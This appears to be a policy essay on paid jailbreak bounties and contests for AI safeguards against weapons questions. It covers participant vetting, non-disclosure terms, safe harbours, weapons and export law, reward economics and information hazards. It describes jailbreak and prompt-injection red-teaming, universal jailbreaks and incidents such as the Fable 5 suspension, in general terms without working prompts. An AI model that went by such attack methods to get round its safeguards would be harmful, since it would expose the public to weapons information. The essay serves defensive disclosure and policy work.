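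OpenAI and Anthropic choose their participants. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and they must already have a ChatGPT account. It also invites people from its list of biology red-teamers. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne. Participants must open their Claude account with an email address that HackerOne issues, which links their attacks to a known person. Neither company publishes its selection criteria.

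An application like this reveals competence better than intentions, since a malicious biologist with a university post would have a good affiliation and plenty of experience. But admitting such a person adds less risk than it might seem when the system is live, because anyone with an ordinary account can attack the same safeguards. A participant also gets the question set, the grader's verdicts, free access and permission to keep attacking.

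Vetting also lets a company choose who checks its work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. They base this on informal discussions and acknowledge that their sample was imperfect.

### What participants may say

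Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement before they join. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to disclose the questions, any jailbreak (even a fixed one), details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them, including jailbreaks that they may not disclose themselves without permission.

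OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI used the same wording in July 2025 and April 2026. The published terms don't say whether people may mention that they took part. "Findings" presumably includes a win, so a winner could not reveal what OpenAI has left out of its announcements.

| Programme | Who may report | Non-disclosure agreement | What the reporter may publish |
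|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | That the programme exists and that they are in it |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants and invitees | Yes | No findings; participation not addressed |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, CBRNE track | Anyone | None mentioned in the announcements | Not stated in the announcements |

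*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from looser terms. They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but would let participants describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They would also let participants warn governments and other affected companies. The present terms leave unclear whether someone may tell OpenAI that a jailbreak reported to Anthropic also works on ChatGPT. Delaying such a warning leaves the second company's users exposed for no obvious benefit.

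Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber channel to political pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic may also have had a better reason for treating biology differently, since a model's answer to a weapons question stays dangerous after the jailbreak is patched. That justifies keeping answers secret, and often prompts too, but not stopping a participant from saying that they found a universal jailbreak in May and the company fixed it in June, because that would tell an attacker very little.

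Strict terms may also put off skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the subject but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". One comment can't show how common this is, and the companies don't publish how many people decline to sign.

People outside the bounty programmes have few good ways to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. According to the article, people who are not in a bounty have nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak, though this slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. The company's security bounty terms of May 2026 give an email address for jailbreaks but exclude them from the bounty, so someone who uses the address can't expect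 payment and has no clear legal protection.

### What contests have released

HackAPrompt has published some of its data, but apparently not the data from the CBRNE track. In June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed one dataset of about 602,000 entries from the first contest and another of about 16,900 from a later track named after Pliny the Liberator. The page gives no reason for the absence of a CBRNE dataset. The organisers may have judged it too dangerous, shared it only with sponsors, or not prepared it for release.

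Organisers need participants' consent to publish their conversations. The organisers of a 2024 contest, in which people tried to extract secrets from guarded chatbots, stated in the rules that they might release entrants' chats. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, they then released the chats under a licence that allows almost any use. This is reasonable when the secret is a made-up password, but a participant's consent doesn't make it safe to publish weapons information.

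Some weapons-related questions are already public. *ClearHarm* released 179 examples of clearly harmful requests, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that cover biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Because a model wrote them, they reveal less than would a list of the steps that a company's experts consider most dangerous.

### Why both publishing and hiding the questions cause problems

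A sponsor that publishes its questions shows attackers which information it considers dangerous. A good question targets a step that is hard, important and poorly explained elsewhere, so ten good questions could point to the difficult parts of a weapons project. Attackers could also prepare before a contest opens, though so could honest participants.

Publishing the test questions also lets companies train their models to refuse those questions without fixing the same weakness elsewhere. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot would leak 40 of its 100 secret recipes when users try a certain trick. A contest based on ten recipes drawn at random would find about four leaks. If the owner sees the ten questions beforehand and fixes only those leaks, the contest will find none, although the chatbot would still leak about 36 recipes.

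When the sponsor writes the questions, keeping them secret hides them from attackers and rival companies but doesn't prevent training to the test. The sponsor also builds the safeguards, so it has the most opportunity to train them on the questions and the most to gain from a good result. Outsiders can't tell whether it has trained on the questions. They also can't check whether the questions are dangerous, whether they are harder than last year's, or whether the grader judged a disputed reply fairly.

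### Sharing results without publishing everything

An independent body could write the questions and judge the replies. The company would learn the questions only when participants put them to its model, so each round would need new ones. This arrangement would still require an agreement about logs. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention would have exposed its private questions. This conflict is harder to resolve in a weapons bounty, because the company needs logs to study successful attacks and catch cheating.

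An outside expert could also hear appeals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish what counts as a severe jailbreak in enough detail for a specialist to apply the standard. A company that overruled the specialist would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in published statistics.

A sponsor that keeps its own questions could at least prove that it didn't change them. Before the contest, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, the pass mark and a long random number. An auditor who later received the originals could recompute the fingerprint and detect any change, such as a pass mark moved after the sponsor saw the results. This check wouldn't show that the questions were good.

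Delayed publication works well for jailbreak prompts, which become much less dangerous once every affected company has blocked them. That may take longer than the first company's fix. Answers containing weapons information should stay unpublished. A retired test question may still reveal which threats experts fear, so a sponsor should judge each question separately instead of releasing the whole set on a fixed date.

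Organisers can also share different amounts of information with different groups. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which people attacked AI agents with hidden instructions. The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark and published the testing software without most of the attacks. Each participating company received all the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while the British and American government institutes received everything. A weapons bounty could adapt this by publishing its method and results, giving prompts to affected companies, and letting only a government institute see the full answers.

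Companies can already share jailbreaks with each other. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use it. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic on its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A shared scale would make it easier for one company to understand another's warning.

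### Laws on weapons information

Participants also have to consider the criminal law, which differs between countries.

In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving the information to a particular person while knowing that they intend such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Someone who sends a jailbroken answer to a sponsor so the sponsor can fix the flaw has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Posting the answer online could be reckless without breaking this law.

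Britain's law applies more readily to a participant. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose. A participant in London who saves a detailed, accurate weapons answer, the kind a bounty rewards, could therefore fall within the offence. The risk is lower for less useful answers, and saving one too vague to help anyone probably would not be an offence.

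The British law allows a defence of reasonable excuse and lists academic research and journalism as examples. Paid red-teaming isn't listed, but the list is not exhaustive, and an invitation from the sponsor would be good evidence of a legitimate purpose. A hobbyist in an open contest would have less evidence.

The US Atomic Energy Act matters little to a biology bounty but could matter to a CBRNE contest, which also covers nuclear weapons. Disclosing weapons information that the Act makes secret is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that the information will be used in that way. The government can also ask a court to stop publication. In 1979 it obtained an order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the article's author had relied on unclassified sources.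 The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

The US Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and people with refugee protection are exempt. Controlled technology includes some technical information about producing listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals. The regulations don't apply to information already published without restrictions, which should include most textbook answers. They might still apply to an unpublished technical detail that a sponsor's expert put in a rubric, and sharing it under a non-disclosure agreement would not count as publishing it. A sponsor with foreign participants may therefore need a licence before showing them such a detail.

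### What a sponsor's permission covers

Companies' terms of service cause problems for researchers more often than weapons laws do. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of several leading companies prohibited jailbreaking. They say OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. A company could also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised computer access, or under the part of US copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections.

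Some violations of the copyright provision are crimes when committed wilfully and for private financial gain. Someone who attacks a model without permission in the hope of a reward fits that description better than an unpaid academic does, but it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as bypassing a technical protection.

A bounty's permission removes most of the conflict with the sponsor's terms. Anthropic authorises accepted participants to attack only the copy of the model that it gives them, and only for red-teaming. A participant who wants to test a jailbreak on a rival's chatbot needs the rival's permission too. A sponsor also can't grant an export licence, change British law or promise that prosecutors will leave a participant alone. Anthropic's security bounty requires participants to obey all applicable laws and excludes people under sanctions and residents of countries under US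 sanctions.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report security flaws in good faith, but the promise does not cover adversarial testing of its models. The public terms of the biology bounty contain no such promise, though the agreement participants sign may include one.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow certain rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. To avoid favouritism, a company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers,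 or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

The legal promise would carry little risk for weapons research because protection would depend on people's conduct, so someone who published a weapons recipe would not qualify. The technical promise is riskier because a malicious person could use a research account to gather answers for weeks before anyone judged their conduct. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies would struggle to tell researchers from attackers and suggest that some exemptions may need review in advance. That review should be compulsory for weapons questions. The arrangement would then resemble the existing vetted bounties, except that someone other than the company could choose the participants.

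In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre and colleagues, however, found the scope of that safe harbour ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

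Longpre and a larger group made a broader proposal in 2025. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal and technical safe harbours, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The centre would help most with universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It would also hold a collection of working attacks that thieves would want, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

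HackerOne turned part of the legal proposal into a standard agreement in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The promise applies only to systems the company owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026). In its guidance, HackerOne lists safety bypasses among the behaviours covered and advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. Four months later, Anthropic's security bounty, which HackerOne hosts, still left that decision to Anthropic's "sole determination", a practice for which Longpre and colleagues had criticised Anthropic in 2024.

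Protection from prosecution has advanced less. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's legal chief says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also doesn't cover laws on explosives, nuclear secrets or exports, and the department could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues say guaranteed protection from criminal charges may require legislation.

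The reporting system now exists as a demonstration called FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It prepares one report for all affected developers, security coordinators and incident databases, though at its launch in July it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't accept child sexual abuse material and directs people who find it to the authorities. The launch announcement describes no similar arrangement for answers containing weapons information, so a reporter would have to leave those answers out of the report to avoid sending them to every recipient.

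## The case for and against paying

A reporting system such as FLARE-AI gives people somewhere to send a jailbreak but offers them no money for it. The argument that companies should pay has four premises:

1. Safeguards against weapons questions have universal jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.
2. Outsiders will find some that the company's own staff miss.
3. Money gets outsiders to look for these jailbreaks, and to report them instead of publishing or selling them.
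4. The company can then fix the flaw before anyone uses it to build a weapon.

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gave much the same reasons for bug bounties in general when Anthropic announced its first one. Hardly anyone disputes that the jailbreaks exist. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to them is probably impossible, and that it wants to find the major ones before malicious people do. The other premises are easier to doubt, and the argument does not account for the weapons information that the search itself produces.

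### Whether a company needs a bounty to find them

Instead of running a bounty, a company could hire specialists by the hour or rely on government testers. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty broke a system that its participants had not broken. Both alternatives would also involve fewer testers, so fewer people would see the questions.

A bounty isn't clearly cheaper than hiring a specialist either. In its public demonstration of February 2025, Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour. A specialist who charges $150 an hour would be the better buy if they were more than ten times as productive, which is quite possible when searching for something as rare as a universal jailbreak.

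A bounty reaches people the company wouldn't have known to hire, such as the prize-winner who came to red-teaming from psychology and biology. Failed attacks are also useful. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming to compare classifiers that need less compute, without running a new contest for each one.

Outsiders also find jailbreaks without a bounty. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, when Anthropic's jailbreak bounty covered only biology. Amazon offers Claude to its own customers, so it had a commercial reason to look. The episode supports the claim that outsiders find jailbreaks that staff miss, but it doesn't show that they need to be paid to do so.

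### Money, fame and other buyers

Many people will attack a model without being paid. Anthropic offered no prize when it opened its public demonstration, then announced one after two days. The four successful entrants all finished in the last two days, after the announcement, but they had also had more time to practise by then, so the timing doesn't show that the prize led to their success.

Bounties have to compete with fame, because a jailbreaker who posts a success online can have an audience the same day, while a bounty winner has to keep quiet. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic replied publicly to Pliny the Liberator's screenshots from Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, says the model went offline because of Pliny's post, but Anthropic says the government acted on Amazon's report. Anthropic's account is more credible, because it dealt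 with the government directly and Hall was writing only four days after the order. Still, a jailbreaker who believes Hall's version has a strong reason to publish.

A higher reward won't attract people who object to secrecy. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast summary, says that Pliny took part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and then argued for making its data public. If that challenge was the February 2025 demonstration, publishing all the data would have been a mistake, because the questions were about chemical weapons. Releasing only the prompts, once Anthropic had blocked them, would meet part of the demand.

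Jailbreakers can also sell to 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI systems set up by the browser maker Mozilla. 0DIN also keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and offers companies a scanner. It pays $500 to $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak, far less than the $35,000 offered for a universal one, so it is more useful to someone whose jailbreak is too narrow for a weapons bounty or works on a model whose developer pays nothing. A buyer like 0DIN can put pressure on developers that ignore reports, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain a problem.

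An honest finder is unlikely to sell a jailbreak to a terrorist group at any price, but a dishonest one could sell it to both the group and the sponsor, since the sponsor can't tell who else has a copy. Payment therefore protects the public only if the company also fixes the flaw.

Anthropic wants its bounty to be "one central legitimate channel" for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, and since May 2025 it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums. If it paid in full for these, someone could post a jailbreak anonymously and then claim the reward. The bounty's terms offer up to $35,000 for a "novel" jailbreak. The word "novel" may be meant to prevent this, but the terms don't define it.

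A finder also has little power to bargain. Anthropic's separate security bounty forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure. This rule prevents extortion, but a similar rule for jailbreaks would require the finder to hand over the technique before knowing how much the sponsor would pay for it. That is easier to accept from a sponsor with a record of paying fairly. In the public demonstration, Anthropic promised $30,000 in prizes and paid another $25,000 to two entrants who had not qualified for those prizes.

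Raising a reward can also encourage people to delay reporting. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and reported it in late July could have earned $50,000 instead of $25,000. When OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November, it promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. It made no such promise in its July announcement on the biology bounty.

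### How the rewards compare

OpenAI's top payout for a security flaw is now more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak and almost five times Anthropic's.

| Sponsor and flaw | Top reward |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, universal biology jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, universal biology jailbreak | $35,000 |
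| OpenAI, other critical security flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses |
| Microsoft, critical security flaw in Copilot | $30,000 |
| Google, attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship AI product | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, public Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 |

The OpenAI security figures come from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the Safety Bug Bounty figure comes from Quinn's article for the news site DIGIT. A universal jailbreak earns more than most critical security flaws, so OpenAI does not treat it as a minor problem. The $172,000 payout is for exceptional findings and includes bonuses for report quality and loyalty, so a researcher reporting a first flaw is unlikely to receive it.

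A company has a financial reason to pay more for security flaws than for jailbreaks that reveal weapons information. It loses business and may face lawsuits if attackers steal its customers' data, but most of the harm from a weapon built with its model falls on the victims, who may never have been its customers. A jailbreak bounty based on the company's own losses will therefore be too low to reflect the harm to the public.

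A reward has to be high enough to attract people who can find the flaw, but it doesn't have to match the damage it might prevent. The amount needed depends on how long the search takes.

### What participants earn per hour

If people find universal jailbreaks at a rate of r per hour and each one earns a reward R, the expected pay per hour is

r × R

The table applies the two current top rewards to the search times in Anthropic's campaigns. OpenAI's safeguards may be easier or harder to break, so the OpenAI column is only illustrative.

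| Basis for the estimate | Hours per universal jailbreak | Pay per hour at $35,000 | Pay per hour at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four finds against the oldest system | 27 | $1,296 | $1,852 |
| The one find against the second system | 100 | $350 | $500 |
| Oldest system, counting everyone's hours | About 1,500 | $23 | $33 |
| Final system, counting everyone's hours | At least 570 | At most $61 | At most $88 |

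The two highest rates leave out participants who found nothing. The 1,500 is a rough estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues don't give the total hours for the oldest system. It assumes that participants sent about 114 queries an hour, as they did in the final campaign. Their 695,000 queries would then have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 for each of the four universal jailbreaks they produced.

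The 570 hours for the final system is a statistical lower limit, because nobody in that campaign found a universal jailbreak. The true search time could be much longer, and the hourly pay much lower. These figures also exclude awards for partial success.

Actual payments were similarly modest. Excluding survey fees, Anthropic's first bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or $19 an hour. Because the hours are uncertain, the true figure is probably between $12 and $28. The money is also unevenly distributed. In the public demonstration, only four of the 339 participants won anything.

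A specialist who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere would break even on a $35,000 reward if it took 233 hours to win. If this person finds a universal jailbreak every 233 hours on average, they would have a 65% chance of having found nothing after 100 hours and a 37% chance (e⁻¹) after 233. Someone who needs only 20 hours on average would earn the equivalent of $1,750 an hour and would almost certainly find one within 100 hours. The current rewards are therefore a poor bet for everyone except a few experts, whom they pay generously.

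The odds are worse if only the first finder gets paid. OpenAI offered its April 2026 prize of $25,000 on those terms, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. If ten equally skilled people each spent 100 hours and all succeeded, nine of them could miss the main prize, and each person's expected pay would be $25 an hour.

A sponsor could reduce this gamble by paying vetted participants a modest hourly fee plus a bonus for success. At $50 an hour, the 1,736 hours of Anthropic's final campaign would have cost about $87,000 before bonuses, which is affordable for a company that offers up to $172,000 for one security flaw. An hourly fee would also let capable people keep working when they would otherwise give up. Some people would bill for hours in which they made little effort, so the sponsor would need to check participants' logs.

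### Whether a reported jailbreak gets fixed

After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days, with the model offline and the government involved. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Repeating this for every reported technique would gradually make the model less useful, and some techniques would still work.

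How much each fix helps depends on how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose 20 tricks can get recipes out of a restaurant's chatbot, and a bounty leads the owner to block five. A thief who searches at random will then need about a third longer to find one that works. If there are 1,000 tricks, blocking five makes the search only 0.5% longer. But if the owner fixes a weakness that half the tricks share, the search takes twice as long in either case.

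The value of a bounty depends on whether the company fixes weaknesses that many jailbreaks share or blocks individual prompts. Anthropic has done both. It made a broader fix when it replaced its separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange.

0DIN's tests suggest that models become harder to jailbreak over time. Hall reports that 130 techniques from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Part of the drop from 91 to 11 may reflect Fable 5's unusually broad blocking, and the suspension cut the testing short. Hall doesn't say how many of the techniques were relevant to weapons, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from paid reports.

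### Why some companies don't pay

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties for AI flaws. Google pays for attacks that harm another user or expose data, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes it as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, Google's safety teams address these issues by training the whole model over the long term. That is a good reason not to pay for each prompt, but it doesn't rule out paying for a universal jailbreak, which could help those teams find what the training has missed.

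Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* doesn't normally pay for content-related issues or for prompt attacks that affect only the attacker, though people can still report harmful content. Microsoft tells people to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Someone who got weapons information out of Copilot could therefore be referred to OpenAI, whose public programme also excludes jailbreaks. They might not be eligible for OpenAI's private bounty either, because it is limited to accepted applicants and the models OpenAI names.

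OpenAI's position has changed since 2023, when it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its public Safety Bug Bounty still reflects this view, since OpenAI considers flaws outside the listed categories only if they create a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Yet OpenAI now pays $50,000 for a biology jailbreak, which is no easier to fix than other jailbreaks. It evidently thinks a sufficiently dangerous weakness is worth paying to know about, even if there is no simple fix.

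Paying is the more defensible position because a company that learns of a universal jailbreak can monitor for it, suspend accounts that use it or delay a release while it works on a better safeguard. The case for paying is much weaker when a jailbreak produces only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, and OpenAI excludes both.

### What the search itself spreads

A weapons bounty pays people to seek information most of them would not otherwise look for. Participants learn which questions the sponsor considers dangerous, and successful attacks leave hazardous text in the company's logs and possibly on participants' computers.

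In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Lewis, Millett and colleagues advise researchers to anticipate hazards before starting work, to consider how far new information would help both good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. By that standard, the answers in a bounty offer too little benefit for their risk. The sponsor needs the prompts, since it can already get similar answers from its own model without safeguards, but a malicious person would want the answers too.

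Anthropic's biology bounty pays more for replies with more detail, so a participant who has already shown that the safeguards fail can earn more by extracting further hazardous information. Its security bounty, by contrast, tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists. Detail matters in the biology bounty because a vague reply doesn't show that an attacker would get useful help. But Anthropic could pay for a fixed level of detail and have its own staff test whether the technique yields more.

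Bounties are unlikely to give terrorists the idea of asking a chatbot, since some have already done so. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, for purposes such as designing explosive devices. The article also quotes Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, who anticipates a major disruption involving AI and biology within a year, possibly "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". If he is right, it becomes more important to find jailbreaks early, but also to keep the answers they produce from spreading.

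Paying a small, vetted group to attack a live system probably adds only a modest risk. An open contest on weapons questions is harder to defend, because it teaches more people to seek this information and the organisers know less about who those people are.

### Harmless stand-in questions

A sponsor could avoid most of these hazards by having people attack safeguards on a harmless subject. Anthropic says its classifier method can be adapted to any topic. The company could, for example, write a constitution that forbids bread recipes but allows other cooking, use it to train a classifier, and invite the public to extract the recipes. It could then publish the questions, the rubrics and every winning reply. Bakers could check the answers, and nobody would need to sign a non-disclosure agreement to protect the recipes.

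Such a contest would test much of the real system. It could reveal disguised requests that the classifier misses and show whether one technique works across many questions. It could also expose errors in the surrounding software, like the one in Anthropic's first bounty.

But the bread classifier would be trained on different examples from the classifier that protects the public, so it might have different weaknesses. The main model might also provide a recipe more readily than weapons information, because its developer has trained it to refuse weapons requests. And bread has no equivalent of vaccine research, where legitimate and dangerous work overlap, so the contest would miss attacks that depend on a plausible scientific cover story. A closer stand-in would forbid one harmless branch of microbiology, such as the genetics of baker's yeast, and allow the rest.

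Another option is to use harmless questions that the live classifier already blocks. In its August 2026 announcement on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic said it deliberately blocks some biology requests that are very likely benign. Experts could choose some of these requests, and participants would try to get the deployed model to answer them despite its actual classifier. If skilled participants failed, that would be good evidence that the most dangerous information was well protected, since the classifier should recognise clearly harmful content more easily than borderline content. Success would prove less, because a technique that works on borderline requests may not work on clearly harmful ones. In June 2026 Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor ones of this kind, though it was discussing the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

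The sponsor could deal with that uncertainty by paying in two stages. A participant would receive part of the reward for a technique that worked on the harmless questions. A few of the company's staff would then try the technique on the real weapons questions, and the participant would receive the rest if it worked there too. The hazardous answers would stay inside the company, and participants would never see the weapons questions.

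This would make the work harder for participants, who couldn't adjust a technique that failed on the real questions without learning something about why it failed. Staff might also give up on a technique that its inventor could have made work. The sponsor would therefore still need some vetted experts to attack the weapons safeguards directly, but it could open the rest of the search to anyone.
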